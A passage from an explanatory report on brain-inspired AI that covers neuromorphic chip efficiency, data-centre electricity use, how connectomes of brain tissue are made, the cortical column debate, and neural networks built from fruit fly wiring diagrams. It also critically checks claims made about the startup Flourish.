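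Placing a GPU's main memory next to its arithmetic circuits would save energy, but it requires different hardware. Software can reduce the power drawn by idle circuits only by keeping the chip busy or slowing it down, so further savings there also require different hardware.

### Results from neuromorphic chips

Intel's Loihi 2 chip keeps its memory beside its computing circuits and processes signals as events. Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to the chip. The model's weights can take only three values, and it keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing history. They estimated that Loihi 2 would use 0.405 joules per token, about half as much as transformers of similar size on the Jetson Orin Nano, and produce text almost three times as fast. These estimates imply a power draw of about 17 watts.

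These estimates are preliminary, and the models were not equally good. The Loihi model averaged about 40% on six language tests, while one of the Jetson transformers averaged 51%. When both chips ran the same 370-million-parameter model, an H100 used less energy than Loihi 2 to read long prompts, at 0.9 millijoules per token against 3.7 for a 16,000-token prompt.

The model's performance on the H100 matters more for Flourish. The design saved energy on a neuromorphic chip, but on this GPU it used about 10 joules per token when generating text for one user, compared with 5.5 to 8.2 joules for a transformer with the same number of parameters. Although the model was very small and the chip large, the result casts doubt on the idea that a brain-inspired architecture will save energy on whatever hardware runs it.

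Intel's Hala Point research machine combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel's main efficiency figure for it is in operations per second per watt, which does not show how much energy it would need to run an LLM.

IBM's NorthPole chip is inspired by the brain, but it carries out ordinary neural-network arithmetic rather than imitating the brain's pulses. It keeps all the weights in memory on the chip. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token.

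| Chip | Task | Baseline | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Generating text, 370 million parameters | Similar-sized transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano | About 2 times better (estimate) |
| NorthPole | Generating text, 3 billion parameters | H100, one request at a time | 72.7 times better |
| NorthPole | Generating text, 3 billion parameters | L4 GPU, 64 requests at a time | 2.2 times better |
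| NorthPole | Recognising images | GPUs made with similar 12-nanometre technology | 25 times better |

The image result comes from TechRadar. In the two text results, the same chip running the same model looks 33 times better against one GPU than against another, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. Appuswamy and colleagues also used the GPUs' rated power instead of measuring it, which may have made the GPUs look worse, but the GPUs had the advantage of newer manufacturing technology. NorthPole's clearest strength was speed, since it matched or beat the GPUs' efficiency without making users wait for a large batch.

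NorthPole's main weakness is its small memory. Each chip holds 224 megabytes, compared with 180 gigabytes on a B200. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) needed 84 cards to run a model with 8 billion parameters and calculated that one with 120 billion would need 440 cards in two racks. Chung and colleagues ran that larger model on a single B200.

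That many cards also need servers to hold them. DeBole and colleagues' full rack draws 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. If each copy serves 28 users and gives each a token every 2.8 milliseconds, as their description suggests, the rack produces 30,000 tokens a second and uses about 1 joule per token. Qwen 3 32B, which has four times as many parameters, used about 0.26 joules per token on the B200, including the allowance for other equipment, though each user received text more slowly.

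Specialised chips have other disadvantages. *The xPU-athalon* found that some of them draw more power when idle than GPUs do, with chips from Cerebras drawing up to 80% of their rated maximum. GPUs can train and run almost any new model, whereas NorthPole runs models that were trained elsewhere. That would be a serious limitation for a system meant to keep learning. NorthPole remains a research prototype, although in June 2026 Dharmendra Modha, one of its designers, linked to news that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested it in flight.

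### Data-centre electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by centres that focus on AI grew by 50%. The IEA puts the total at 1.5% of world electricity demand. It expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today and about 3% of world demand.

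The Next Web's article on Flourish cited an older IEA projection that consumption, which was 460 terawatt-hours in 2022, would nearly double by the end of 2026. That projection seems too high given the 2025 figure, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same facilities.

Consumption is rising even though AI is rapidly becoming more efficient. The IEA estimates that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But people are using AI more, and video generation, reasoning and tasks carried out by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

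A twelvefold saving from Cortex AI might therefore lead people to use more AI instead of reducing total electricity demand. If the energy used per task kept falling at the IEA's rate, other developers would cut it twelvefold in little more than a year, while Flourish expects its breakthrough to take about five years.

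## How brain tissue becomes a wiring diagram

Flourish's neuroscientists need connectomes to look for design rules in the wiring of the cortex. A connectome maps the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses between them. One of the best-documented maps of the cortex comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a US intelligence research programme. Catalio says the idea for Flourish came from that programme. MICrONS researchers mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex and published figures for almost every step.

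### Why connectomics uses electrons

A light microscope cannot separate two points that are closer together than about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 500 nanometres and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, d is about 180 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are less than 100 nanometres across and lie packed against one another, so under a light microscope they blur together.

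Nineteenth-century anatomists got around this with a stain, discovered by Camillo Golgi in 1873, that colours only a few neurons at random. The stain shows a cell's shape but not the unstained neighbours the cell connects to, so it can't produce a connectome, which has to include every cell.

*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) explains that electrons have wavelengths at least ten thousand times shorter than visible light. Connectomics uses only part of that advantage. The pixels in the MICrONS images are about 4 nanometres wide, a forty-fifth of the resolution limit for green light, and smaller pixels would make the data even harder to store.

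### From tissue to images

Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals that bind its proteins together and stop it from decaying. They then soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to the fatty membranes around cells and make the membranes visible under an electron microscope. Finally, they replace the water with resin, which hardens into a block firm enough to slice.

The slices have to be extremely thin because fibres from different depths would overlap in an image of a thick one. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS team cut 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick, and collected them on tape. The machine ran for 12 days, and people watched it around the clock in shifts, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row. Software can usually follow an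 axon across one missing section, but a wider gap can break thousands of axons at once. The team also had to change the knife partway through, which split the data into two parts that they reconstructed separately.

Other labs image first and cut afterwards. A scanning electron microscope records the top surface of the block, a blade or a beam of ions removes a thin layer, and the microscope records the new surface. The images line up more easily because the block stays in place, but removing a layer destroys it, so nobody can image it again.

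Five automated microscopes took about six months to image the MICrONS sections and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of raw data. The part the team chose to map consisted of about 95 million small images. Software stitched these into one picture per section and roughly stacked the pictures in order. Neural networks then estimated how far each point had shifted from one section to the next, which corrected distortions around cracks and folds. Large folds still caused most of the later tracing errors.

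### From images to cells and synapses

The next step, segmentation, is to decide which parts of the images belong to the same cell. A neural network estimates how likely each pair of neighbouring voxels (three-dimensional pixels) is to lie inside the same cell. The software groups voxels into fragments, then joins two fragments if the average likelihood along their shared border is high. Google's researchers instead use flood-filling networks, which start from one point and spread outwards until they have filled the cell, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone*.

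Both methods make two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins parts of different neurons. In the MICrONS data, the software initially merged 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects.

Another network finds the synapses and identifies the cells on either side. Bae and colleagues' software detected 524 million synapses. When they compared its results with 8,611 synapses marked by hand, 96% of its detections were real, and it had found 89% of the real synapses. At those rates, about 21 million of the 524 million detections are false, and the software missed about 62 million real synapses.

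Scattered errors of this kind matter less than errors in tracing. A missed synapse removes one connection, while wrongly merging two axons can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong neuron. People therefore spend most of their correction time on axons. Dendrites, the thicker branches that receive a neuron's inputs, need much less work. Bae and colleagues found that 99% of the inputs the software assigned to a cell were correct without manual correction.

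Correcting one axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. If the average axon needed 300 edits and a proofreader made 500 a week, correcting the axons of all 84,035 neurons that the team had separated would take about 1,000 person-years. By September 2024, the team and its collaborators had made more than a million edits but had proofread the axons of only 1,433 neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, and many of those axons were still incomplete.

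According to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025), a system called CAVE let neuroscientists outside the project correct the same data, and citizen scientists and paid proofreaders later used it to correct fruit fly data. Another program made more than 164,000 of the MICrONS edits automatically. Even so, human proofreading accounted for about 95% of the cost of the fruit fly brain map finished in 2024, according to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*.

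### The size and cost of a map

Each MICrONS voxel measures 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, or 640 cubic nanometres. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres, so it holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ voxels. At one byte each, that is 1.6 petabytes, which Lab Manager compares to 22 years of continuous high-definition video.

| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Images at this resolution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
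| Fruit fly brain | 0.1 mm³ | 140,000 | 0.16 petabytes | More than $40 million |
| Sample of mouse cortex | 1 mm³ | About 100,000 | 1.6 petabytes | – |
| Mouse brain | 500 mm³ | 70 million | 780 petabytes | $10 billion (estimate) |
| Human brain | About 1 million mm³ | 86 billion | 1.6 million petabytes | – |

The five MICrONS microscopes would take about 250 years to image a whole mouse brain and about 500,000 years to image a human brain. Balwit describes a plan in which 20 microscopes image a mouse brain in five years by recording a combined 3.2 billion voxels a second. Each would have to work about six times as fast as a MICrONS microscope.

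The $10 billion estimate for a mouse brain comes from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which Balwit cites along with a timetable of about 15 years. The estimate works out at $20 million per cubic millimetre, so Flourish's entire $500 million would pay for 25 cubic millimetres, or 5% of a mouse brain.

But Flourish could study a cortical column without mapping a whole brain. A column half a millimetre wide and one millimetre deep has a volume of about 0.2 cubic millimetres, so mapping one would cost about $4 million at the same price per cubic millimetre. The company could afford to map dozens. It could also begin with the MICrONS data, which anyone can download.

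### Swollen tissue and barcoded neurons

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can show finer detail. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the one in disposable nappies. When they rinse the gel, it swells and pulls the proteins apart evenly. If the tissue grows eightfold in each direction, a light microscope that can separate points 180 nanometres apart can separate points that were about 23 nanometres apart before the swelling. This resolution is coarser than an electron microscope's but enough to tell most axons from their neighbours. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular molecules so that they show up in colour, whereas electron microscope images are grey.

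E11 Bio, a non-profit research group in California, uses this colour to reduce proofreading. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to make neurons in a living brain produce small protein tags. Each neuron produces a random combination of them, which serves as its barcode. With 17 tags, each present or absent, there would be 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible barcodes. When the software loses track of an axon and finds a possible continuation, it can check whether the barcodes match.

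A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so with 100,000 barcodes, about 700 neurons would share each one. Balwit's statement that no two cells have the same combination therefore cannot be true of the whole brain. The method can still work, because the software only needs to distinguish fibres close enough together to be mistaken for one another.

E11 aims to produce a complete mouse connectome in five years for $100 million, a hundredth of the Wellcome estimate. If proofreading made up 95% of the cost of a mouse map, as it did for the fly, eliminating it would cut the total twentyfold. Cheaper imaging and computing would have to provide the remaining fivefold cut. E11 does not yet know how much labour the barcodes will save. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, E11's founder, Payne (2024), lists more human-like AI among the uses of such maps, so E11's interests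 overlap with Flourish's. E11 plans to publish its methods openly, so if they work, both Flourish and its competitors could benefit.

### What MICrONS set out to do

MICrONS had nearly the same goal as Flourish. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, wanted software that could recognise patterns as well as its human analysts, even from only a few examples. In 2016 it committed $100 million to the programme, a fifth of what Flourish has raised, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The Allen Institute, which did the slicing and electron microscopy, had an $18.7 million contract.

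Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, told the magazine that a map might help engineers turn general theories of the brain into software. Such theories leave a huge number of choices open, and most combinations work badly, but measurements from real cortex could rule many of them out. This is more modest and more plausible than claiming that a map would reveal the brain's core algorithm, because the map only has to narrow down existing ideas. The mathematician David Mumford, who was not involved, praised the mapping but doubted that its results would transfer easily to artificial networks.

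IARPA's programme page, *MICrONS*, reports that an algorithm informed by neuroscience beat the state of the art in mid-2019, and that the final algorithms coped better with noise in difficult images. These achievements are narrower than human-like learning from a few examples. They also came years before the main papers on the wiring, published in April 2025, so the completed map probably contributed little to the algorithms. The NIH BRAIN Initiative, which helped fund the later work, is more favourable. In *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, it says the answer to whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns is now closer to "yes".

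### Which neurons connect

The MICrONS researchers recorded the neurons' activity before mapping them. They used a mouse genetically modified so that its excitatory neurons, the ones that make other neurons more likely to fire, glowed when active. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos, computer-generated scenes and moving patterns. A microscope recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons over 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. The researchers showed some clips ten times per session to check that the neurons responded consistently.

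To find the same neurons in the electron microscope images, they then aligned the two sets of images to within about 4 micrometres on average, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. The complete dataset contains more than 200,000 cells, including cells that are not neurons.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the data to test whether neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. The study followed the axons of 148 neurons to 4,811 others whose activity was also known. Neurons that lie close together may both respond alike and have more chances to connect. To account for this, the study compared connected pairs with pairs in which the axon passed within 5 micrometres of the other neuron's dendrites but formed no synapse.

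Connected neurons responded more alike than unconnected ones, both within and between layers of the cortex and between different visual areas. Neurons with similar responses also tended to have larger synapses between them. What a neuron responded to, such as a particular pattern or movement, helped predict its connections, but knowing which part of the scene it responded to did not improve the prediction beyond what could be predicted from how close the fibres were.

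Being close was far from enough for two neurons to connect. In the primary visual cortex, an axon formed only about 1.1 synapses for every millimetre of dendrite within its reach. A model that assumed neurons connect wherever they come close would miss much of how selectively they do so, which supports Flourish's decision to map synapses instead of relying on the shapes of cells.

The study gives less support for copying the rule in AI. Ding and colleagues also trained artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another, on a simple classification task. These networks developed the same preference for connections between similar units, at a similar strength. Removing those connections harmed performance more than removing random ones. The preference therefore seems useful, but ordinary training can produce it without anyone building it in, so Flourish needs to find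 rules that training does not already produce.

### The maps available in 2026

The first connectome, of a roundworm with 302 neurons, took more than a decade and appeared in 1986. By 2021, researchers could map eight worms in two years. A map of a female fruit fly's complete brain followed in 2024, based on 21 million images from Davi Bock's lab.

In September 2026, Google, the Janelia Research Campus and their collaborators published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The map took ten years. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, although the MICrONS sample has about four times as many synapses. Because the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the neurons that control the muscles.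 They can't do this with any map of a piece of mammalian cortex, because most of the connections into and out of the piece have been cut.

Researchers can also compare the male map with the female ones, which helps them distinguish wiring that all flies share from wiring that varies between individuals. The MICrONS data come from only one mouse, so Flourish would have to map more animals to make the same distinction in the cortex.

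Zebrafish larvae, which are vertebrates with tiny, transparent brains, are likely to come next. Google has released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring across the whole brain of one larva. In mammals, the largest maps still cover about a cubic millimetre. One map of human cortex unexpectedly revealed unusually strong connections between pairs of neurons and some axons tied in knots.

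Some researchers in the field are moving away from record-sized samples. Bock told The Transmitter in October 2026 about a $19 million effort to image smaller samples for researchers who don't have their own electron microscopes. Comparing many small samples could be more useful to Flourish than a single large map, because it would show which features recur.

### Is the cortical column a unit of computation?

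Flourish wants to study cortical columns, but neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex is built from them. The idea goes back to Vernon Mountcastle of Johns Hopkins University, who in 1957 published recordings from the part of a cat's cortex that responds to touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the layers, the neurons it passed tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as a bent hair or a moved joint. When he pushed it in at an angle, the kind of stimulus the neurons responded to changed abruptly from one block to the next. Mountcastle concluded that each vertical block works as a unit.

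In a 1978 essay, *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function*, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, one area handles vision and another touch because they receive different inputs.

Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a specific circuit in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex* (1989). They gave brief electrical pulses to the fibres that carry signals into a cat's visual cortex and recorded from inside individual neurons. The neurons were briefly excited, then went quiet for much longer. A model with three groups of neurons reproduced this pattern. Two groups, one in the upper layers and one in the deeper layers, excite themselves and each other, and the third inhibits both.

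The excitation within these groups amplifies weak signals. In a simplified version, a group receives an input I and feeds a fraction r of its own activity a back to itself, so that

a = I + r × a, which gives a = I / (1 − r)

If r is 0.8, the group's activity settles at five times its input. If r reached 1, activity would grow without limit, so the inhibitory neurons have to restrain it. A circuit like this could repeat throughout the cortex without boundaries between columns.

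Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued against the idea of the column itself in a 2005 review, *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Their main example was the ocular dominance column, a strip of visual cortex in which neurons respond more strongly to signals from one eye. Some species have these strips and others don't, and no known visual ability depends on them. They can also vary among animals of the same species, or between parts of one animal's visual cortex. Horton and Adams concluded that the column had failed as a general explanation of the cortex, and that researchers would have to describe the circuits of each area in detail.

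Their argument is convincing against the idea that computation requires columns of similar neurons. It is weaker against Douglas and Martin's circuit, which does not require neighbouring neurons to respond most strongly to the same stimulus.

The mouse data suggest the same. In mouse visual cortex, neurons that prefer lines at different angles are mixed together instead of grouped in columns, but Ding and colleagues found that similar neurons still connect preferentially to each other. Some of these connections run between visual areas, far beyond any single column. The "column" whose connections MICrONS researchers mapped in detail was a block of tissue 100 micrometres wide that they chose for convenience. Inhibitory neurons in it targeted specific cell types, which looks more like repeated wiring rules than a repeated module with borders.

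Researchers do not yet know how far such rules extend. Some of the MICrONS studies found that visual areas differ in the kinds of neurons they contain. All the data come from visual cortex, so they cannot test Mountcastle's claim about the cortex as a whole. To test it, Flourish would need to map similar samples from areas with very different functions, such as vision, movement and planning. Its budget would allow this at the estimated $4 million per column.

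### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even an error-free connectome would not contain everything needed to run the circuit. Electron microscope images show the size of a synapse, which roughly indicates its strength, but not its exact effect on the next neuron. That effect also depends on the receptors and ion channels in the cell's membrane, which the images mostly do not show. Jain and Lichtman point out that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its wiring.

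A wiring diagram may not be enough to explain how a brain works. Neuroscientists have had the roundworm's connectome for 40 years, but they still lack a full account of how the animal's genes, wiring and behaviour fit together, even though it has only 302 neurons. Jain and Lichtman blame the complexity that evolution has built up through many small changes. They suggest using AI to build models that predict what a circuit will do, and counting successful prediction as a form of understanding. That would be useful for medicine, but Flourish also needs principles that engineers can use elsewhere, and a model can predict a circuit's behaviour accurately without revealing any.

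Learning is harder to infer from a connectome. Suppose a synapse's strength rises from 0.8 to 0.9 after an animal learns something. The change might have happened because the two neurons fired together, because a reward followed, or because the circuit corrected an error. A connectome would record only the 0.9. Researchers also cannot map the same tissue before and after learning, because preparing it for the microscope kills it. Flourish's plans for continual learning depend on knowing how and why synapses change.

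Recording activity in the same tissue fills some of the gaps. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an AI model trained on the MICrONS neurons' responses to video. Ding and colleagues used a model of this kind, which they call a digital twin, to estimate how each neuron would respond to 250 clips the mouse had never seen. This let them compare neurons across far more scenes than they had time to show the animal. However, the recordings covered only excitatory neurons, and the mouse was watching videos, not learning a task.

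A study of the elephantnose fish, led by Columbia University and published in September 2026, came closer to explaining learning. The researchers mapped part of the fish's hindbrain that learns to predict incoming signals, and combined this map with other information about how its synapses change. Januszewski and Jain, whose team helped with the mapping, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The circuit resembles the cerebellum, which is separate from the cortex, and scientists already knew a good deal about what the circuit learns. They know much less about what most of the cortex learns, so Flourish will need experiments on living, learning animals at least as much as it needs electron microscopes.

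## AI models built from a fly's wiring diagram

Researchers can run a connectome as an artificial neural network to see what it can do, even though it may not explain how a brain learns. Yu, Qin and colleagues tried this with the brain of a fruit fly larva in *Biological Processing Units* (July 2025). Joshua and Jacob Vogelstein are among the paper's seven authors, and it appears to be the source of the reported tenfold efficiency gain over transformers.

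### Models of the fly itself

Researchers used earlier networks of this kind mainly to understand the fly. In September 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues published a model of the fly's visual system with 64 types of neuron, connected as they are in the animal. They set the properties that a connectome leaves out by training the model to detect motion in video clips. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the team built 50 versions of the model, and the activity in these versions agreed almost entirely with recordings from real flies in 26 studies.

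A member of the team said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that they wanted a motion detector that works the way the fly's does, not the best possible one. Their success shows that wiring can predict much of what neurons do in a circuit biologists already understood well. Predictions for other cells are less reliable. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University recorded the activity of neurons in flies and found that cell types with similar connections did not always respond to similar things.

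Benjamin Cowley, who models the fly's visual system at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, also sees a risk in copying a connectome too exactly, because the copy may miss the general principles of computation that Flourish is looking for.

### The Biological Processing Unit

Yu and colleagues tested whether a complete connectome could do tasks that no fly has faced. They used the connectome of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. The number of synapses in a connection sets the size of its weight, and the neurotransmitter determines whether the weight is positive (excitatory) or negative (inhibitory). These weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the layers that carry data into and out of this fixed network, which Yu and colleagues call a Biological Processing Unit (BPU).

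The core has 430 sensory neurons (S), 2,304 internal neurons (I) and 218 output neurons (O). At each step t, the neurons update like the units of any simple artificial network, with f usually turning negative sums into zero:

S(t+1) = f(Wₛₛ S(t) + Wᵢₛ I(t) + Wₒₛ O(t) + E(t))

I(t+1) = f(Wₛᵢ S(t) + Wᵢᵢ I(t) + Wₒᵢ O(t))

O(t+1) = f(Wₛₒ S(t) + Wᵢₒ I(t) + Wₒₒ O(t))

Wₛᵢ holds the weights of the connections from sensory to internal neurons, and the other Ws follow the same pattern. E is the input from outside, which reaches only the sensory neurons. Suppose an internal neuron has five excitatory synapses from a neuron with activity 0.6 and four inhibitory ones from a neuron with activity 0.5. Its sum is (5 × 0.6) − (4 × 0.5) = 1, so its new activity is 1.

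A picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, enters the model as 784 numbers. The trained input layer turns them into 430 numbers, one for each sensory neuron. If all the neurons start at zero, only the sensory neurons are active after the first step. In the second step, they send signals to one another, to the internal neurons and to any output neurons they connect to directly. From the third step on, the internal neurons also send signals to the output neurons and back to the sensory ones. The number of steps matches the typical length of the fly's sensory pathways. The trained output layer then turns the activity of the 218 output neurons into ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer.

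The trained layers are much larger than the part taken from the fly. The input layer for digits needs 784 × 430 = 337,120 weights, about five times the number of connections in the larva. For small colour photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers, the input layer needs 1.3 million weights.

### What the fly core added on images

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the BPU correctly classified 98% of the test images, compared with 97% for the baseline. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the BPU scored 58% and the baseline 52%.

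The baseline was a conventional network with trained input and output layers of the same size and a fixed, random middle layer. It differs from the BPU in several ways. Most neurons in the BPU have no direct connection to one another, and signals circulate among them for several steps, while the baseline passes its signals straight through. Either difference could explain the six-point gap on CIFAR-10, even if the fly's particular wiring had no effect.

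Both CIFAR-10 scores are also low. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for ordinary networks trained on the same photographs. LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, scored 70.87%, and ResNet18, a common modern one, scored 83.44%.

Yu and colleagues then enlarged the core up to fivefold, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with size. The extra neurons had no counterparts in a real fly, and a statistical model drew their connections at random, preserving only general features such as how densely sensory neurons connect to internal ones. At five times the original size, the real wiring covers one in 25 possible pairs of neurons. Yu and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for scaling up the biological design, but it is equally consistent with the exact wiring mattering little.

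In another test, the images entered through one type of sensory neuron at a time. With few training images, 26 neurons from the respiratory system gave better results than 29 from the visual system. If the larva's wiring contained circuits useful for vision, the visual neurons would be expected to do better. But the larva was only six hours old, and some of its circuits may have been immature.

### Chess and the "ten times" claim

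In the chess test, a model got credit for a puzzle only if it found the whole sequence of moves in the known solution. After training on 10,000 games, a BPU with 232,912 trained weights solved 59% of the puzzles. The paper's abstract rounds this to 60% and calls it "nearly 10x better than any size transformer", which implies that the best transformer solved about 6%.

i-SCOOP's efficiency claim probably comes from this sentence, which compares accuracy after a small amount of training. Yu and colleagues did not measure energy.

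The tenfold figure doesn't measure data efficiency either, which would mean comparing how many games each model needs to reach the same score. The transformer results come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of models trained on up to 10 million games.

| Model | Training games | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| BPU, 0.23 million trained weights | 10,000 | 59% |
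| BPU, 0.23 million trained weights | 100,000 | 61% |
| BPU, 0.23 million trained weights | 1 million | 63% |
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 1 million | 77.5% or 83.3% |
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 10 million | 88.9% |

The transformer has two scores at a million games, one for learning the value of positions and one for learning the value of moves. Ruoss and colleagues measured both on a smaller set of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But the transformer must pass 60% somewhere between 10,000 and a million games, so the BPU may have reached that score with as little as a hundredth of the data. The BPU then hardly improved, and the transformer overtook it.

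The BPU's early lead may have little to do with the fly's wiring. Before the core receives anything, a trained encoder represents the board as a network of 64 squares. Each potential move is a link, labelled to show whether it is legal, captures a piece or defends one. The transformer receives only 77 characters describing the position and has to learn from examples how each piece moves. With only 10,000 games, Ruoss and colleagues' models of 7 million weights or more also began to overfit, meaning that they fitted the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Yu and colleagues report no chess result with a random or rewired core behind the same encoder, so their results don't show how much the fly's wiring contributed.

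The paper's highest chess score, 91.71%, depended on having the program search six moves ahead. For this result, Yu and colleagues also used a different encoder, which brought the model to about 2 million weights. Such a program considers each move, each reply and so on, assumes that both sides choose their best option, and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30⁶, or 729 million, six-move sequences. The program can skip sequences that cannot affect its choice, but even if it skipped as many as possible, it would have to judge about 54,000 positions.

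The 9-million-weight transformer scored 88.9% without search, by judging only the 30 or so moves available. Search also raised the score of AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind chess program, from 82.0% with one of its networks alone to 95.6%. In a fairer comparison, the BPU's 2-million-weight version also beat a transformer of the same size without search, although the encoders again differed.

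### Real wiring against rewired wiring

To find out whether a fly's wiring matters, researchers need a control network with the same number of neurons and connections, but with the connections shuffled. A common way to make one is to pick two connections, from A to B and from C to D, and swap their ends, so that A connects to D and C to B. Each neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs. After millions of swaps, any advantage the real network has over the shuffled one has to come from which neurons connect to which.

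Cho, Kang and Kim ran this test in October at KAIST, a South Korean university, and reported it in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026). They used the male fly map published a month earlier, which has 25.6 million connections between pairs of neurons. Their method is nearly the reverse of the BPU's. They took only the pattern of connections from the fly, gave every connection a random starting weight, and trained all of those weights while keeping the layers that carry data in and out fixed.

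The first task was addition with answers up to 100. The network received a sum such as 38 + 45, updated its neurons 64 times and chose one of 101 answers. It trained on 3,584 sums and was then tested on 792 new ones. Networks with the real wiring averaged 92.77% accuracy over four runs, and the rewired controls averaged 67.93% over eight. The lowest score with the real wiring was 78.79%, and the highest among the rewired controls was 72.47%.

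The second task used a vocabulary of 100 words. The network received simulated signals from the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another. It then had to match these events, and the same events in reverse order, to the right descriptions. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Cho and colleagues tried four ways of assigning words to neurons. Across all four, the real wiring averaged 61.59% and the rewired controls averaged 44.17%. In a further comparison using one of these assignments, the real wiring scored 71.35% and the best of 20 rewired networks scored 58.85%.

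Cho and colleagues had developed their method with that same assignment, which produced the largest gap, 26 points. The gap averaged about 14 points with the other three, which is still large and probably a better guide to the wiring's real benefit.

It is less clear what the wiring contributes. In the real connectome, 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% in the rewired networks. Signals from the legs also take an average of 2.55 steps to reach the output neurons, compared with 1.38 in the rewired networks. Either feature could explain the advantage, and Cho and colleagues suggest new controls that would preserve one at a time. If two-way connections were enough, an engineer could build them into a random network without copying the rest of the fly's wiring. Flourish wants design rules of this kind, and finding this one would take computer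 time and a public map but no new microscopy.

The study does not show that the fly's wiring can compete with good AI models. On the language task, it compared the wiring with only one conventional network, in which every unit connects to every other. That network had the same number of weights but only 5,058 units, and it scored 8.72%, well below what guessing would score. 25.6 million weights is also a lot for adding numbers up to 100.

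Connectomes have also done well on a task closer to what real flies do. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a fly connectome to control the body of a simulated fly. On the sharpest turns, the error in the body's angle was 8.29 with the real wiring and 13.55 with a rewired version. Evolution shaped these connections partly for walking, so an advantage here is less surprising than one in arithmetic.

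### Short wires and better scores

A fly has to keep its wiring short because long axons take up space and energy. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) tested how this affects what the wiring can do. They attached a model of the fly's eye to the 2024 connectome of a female fly, and trained the strength of each connection within a limit set by its number of synapses. One task was to tell circles from stars, after training on images in one half of the visual field and testing on images in the other.

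The real wiring scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. A network with freely rewired connections scored 70%. It had many more long connections, so signals from the eye reached nearly every neuron within two steps. Two other controls that kept the fly's mix of long and short connections scored slightly below the real wiring. The ranking was the same when the networks had to judge which colour had more dots.

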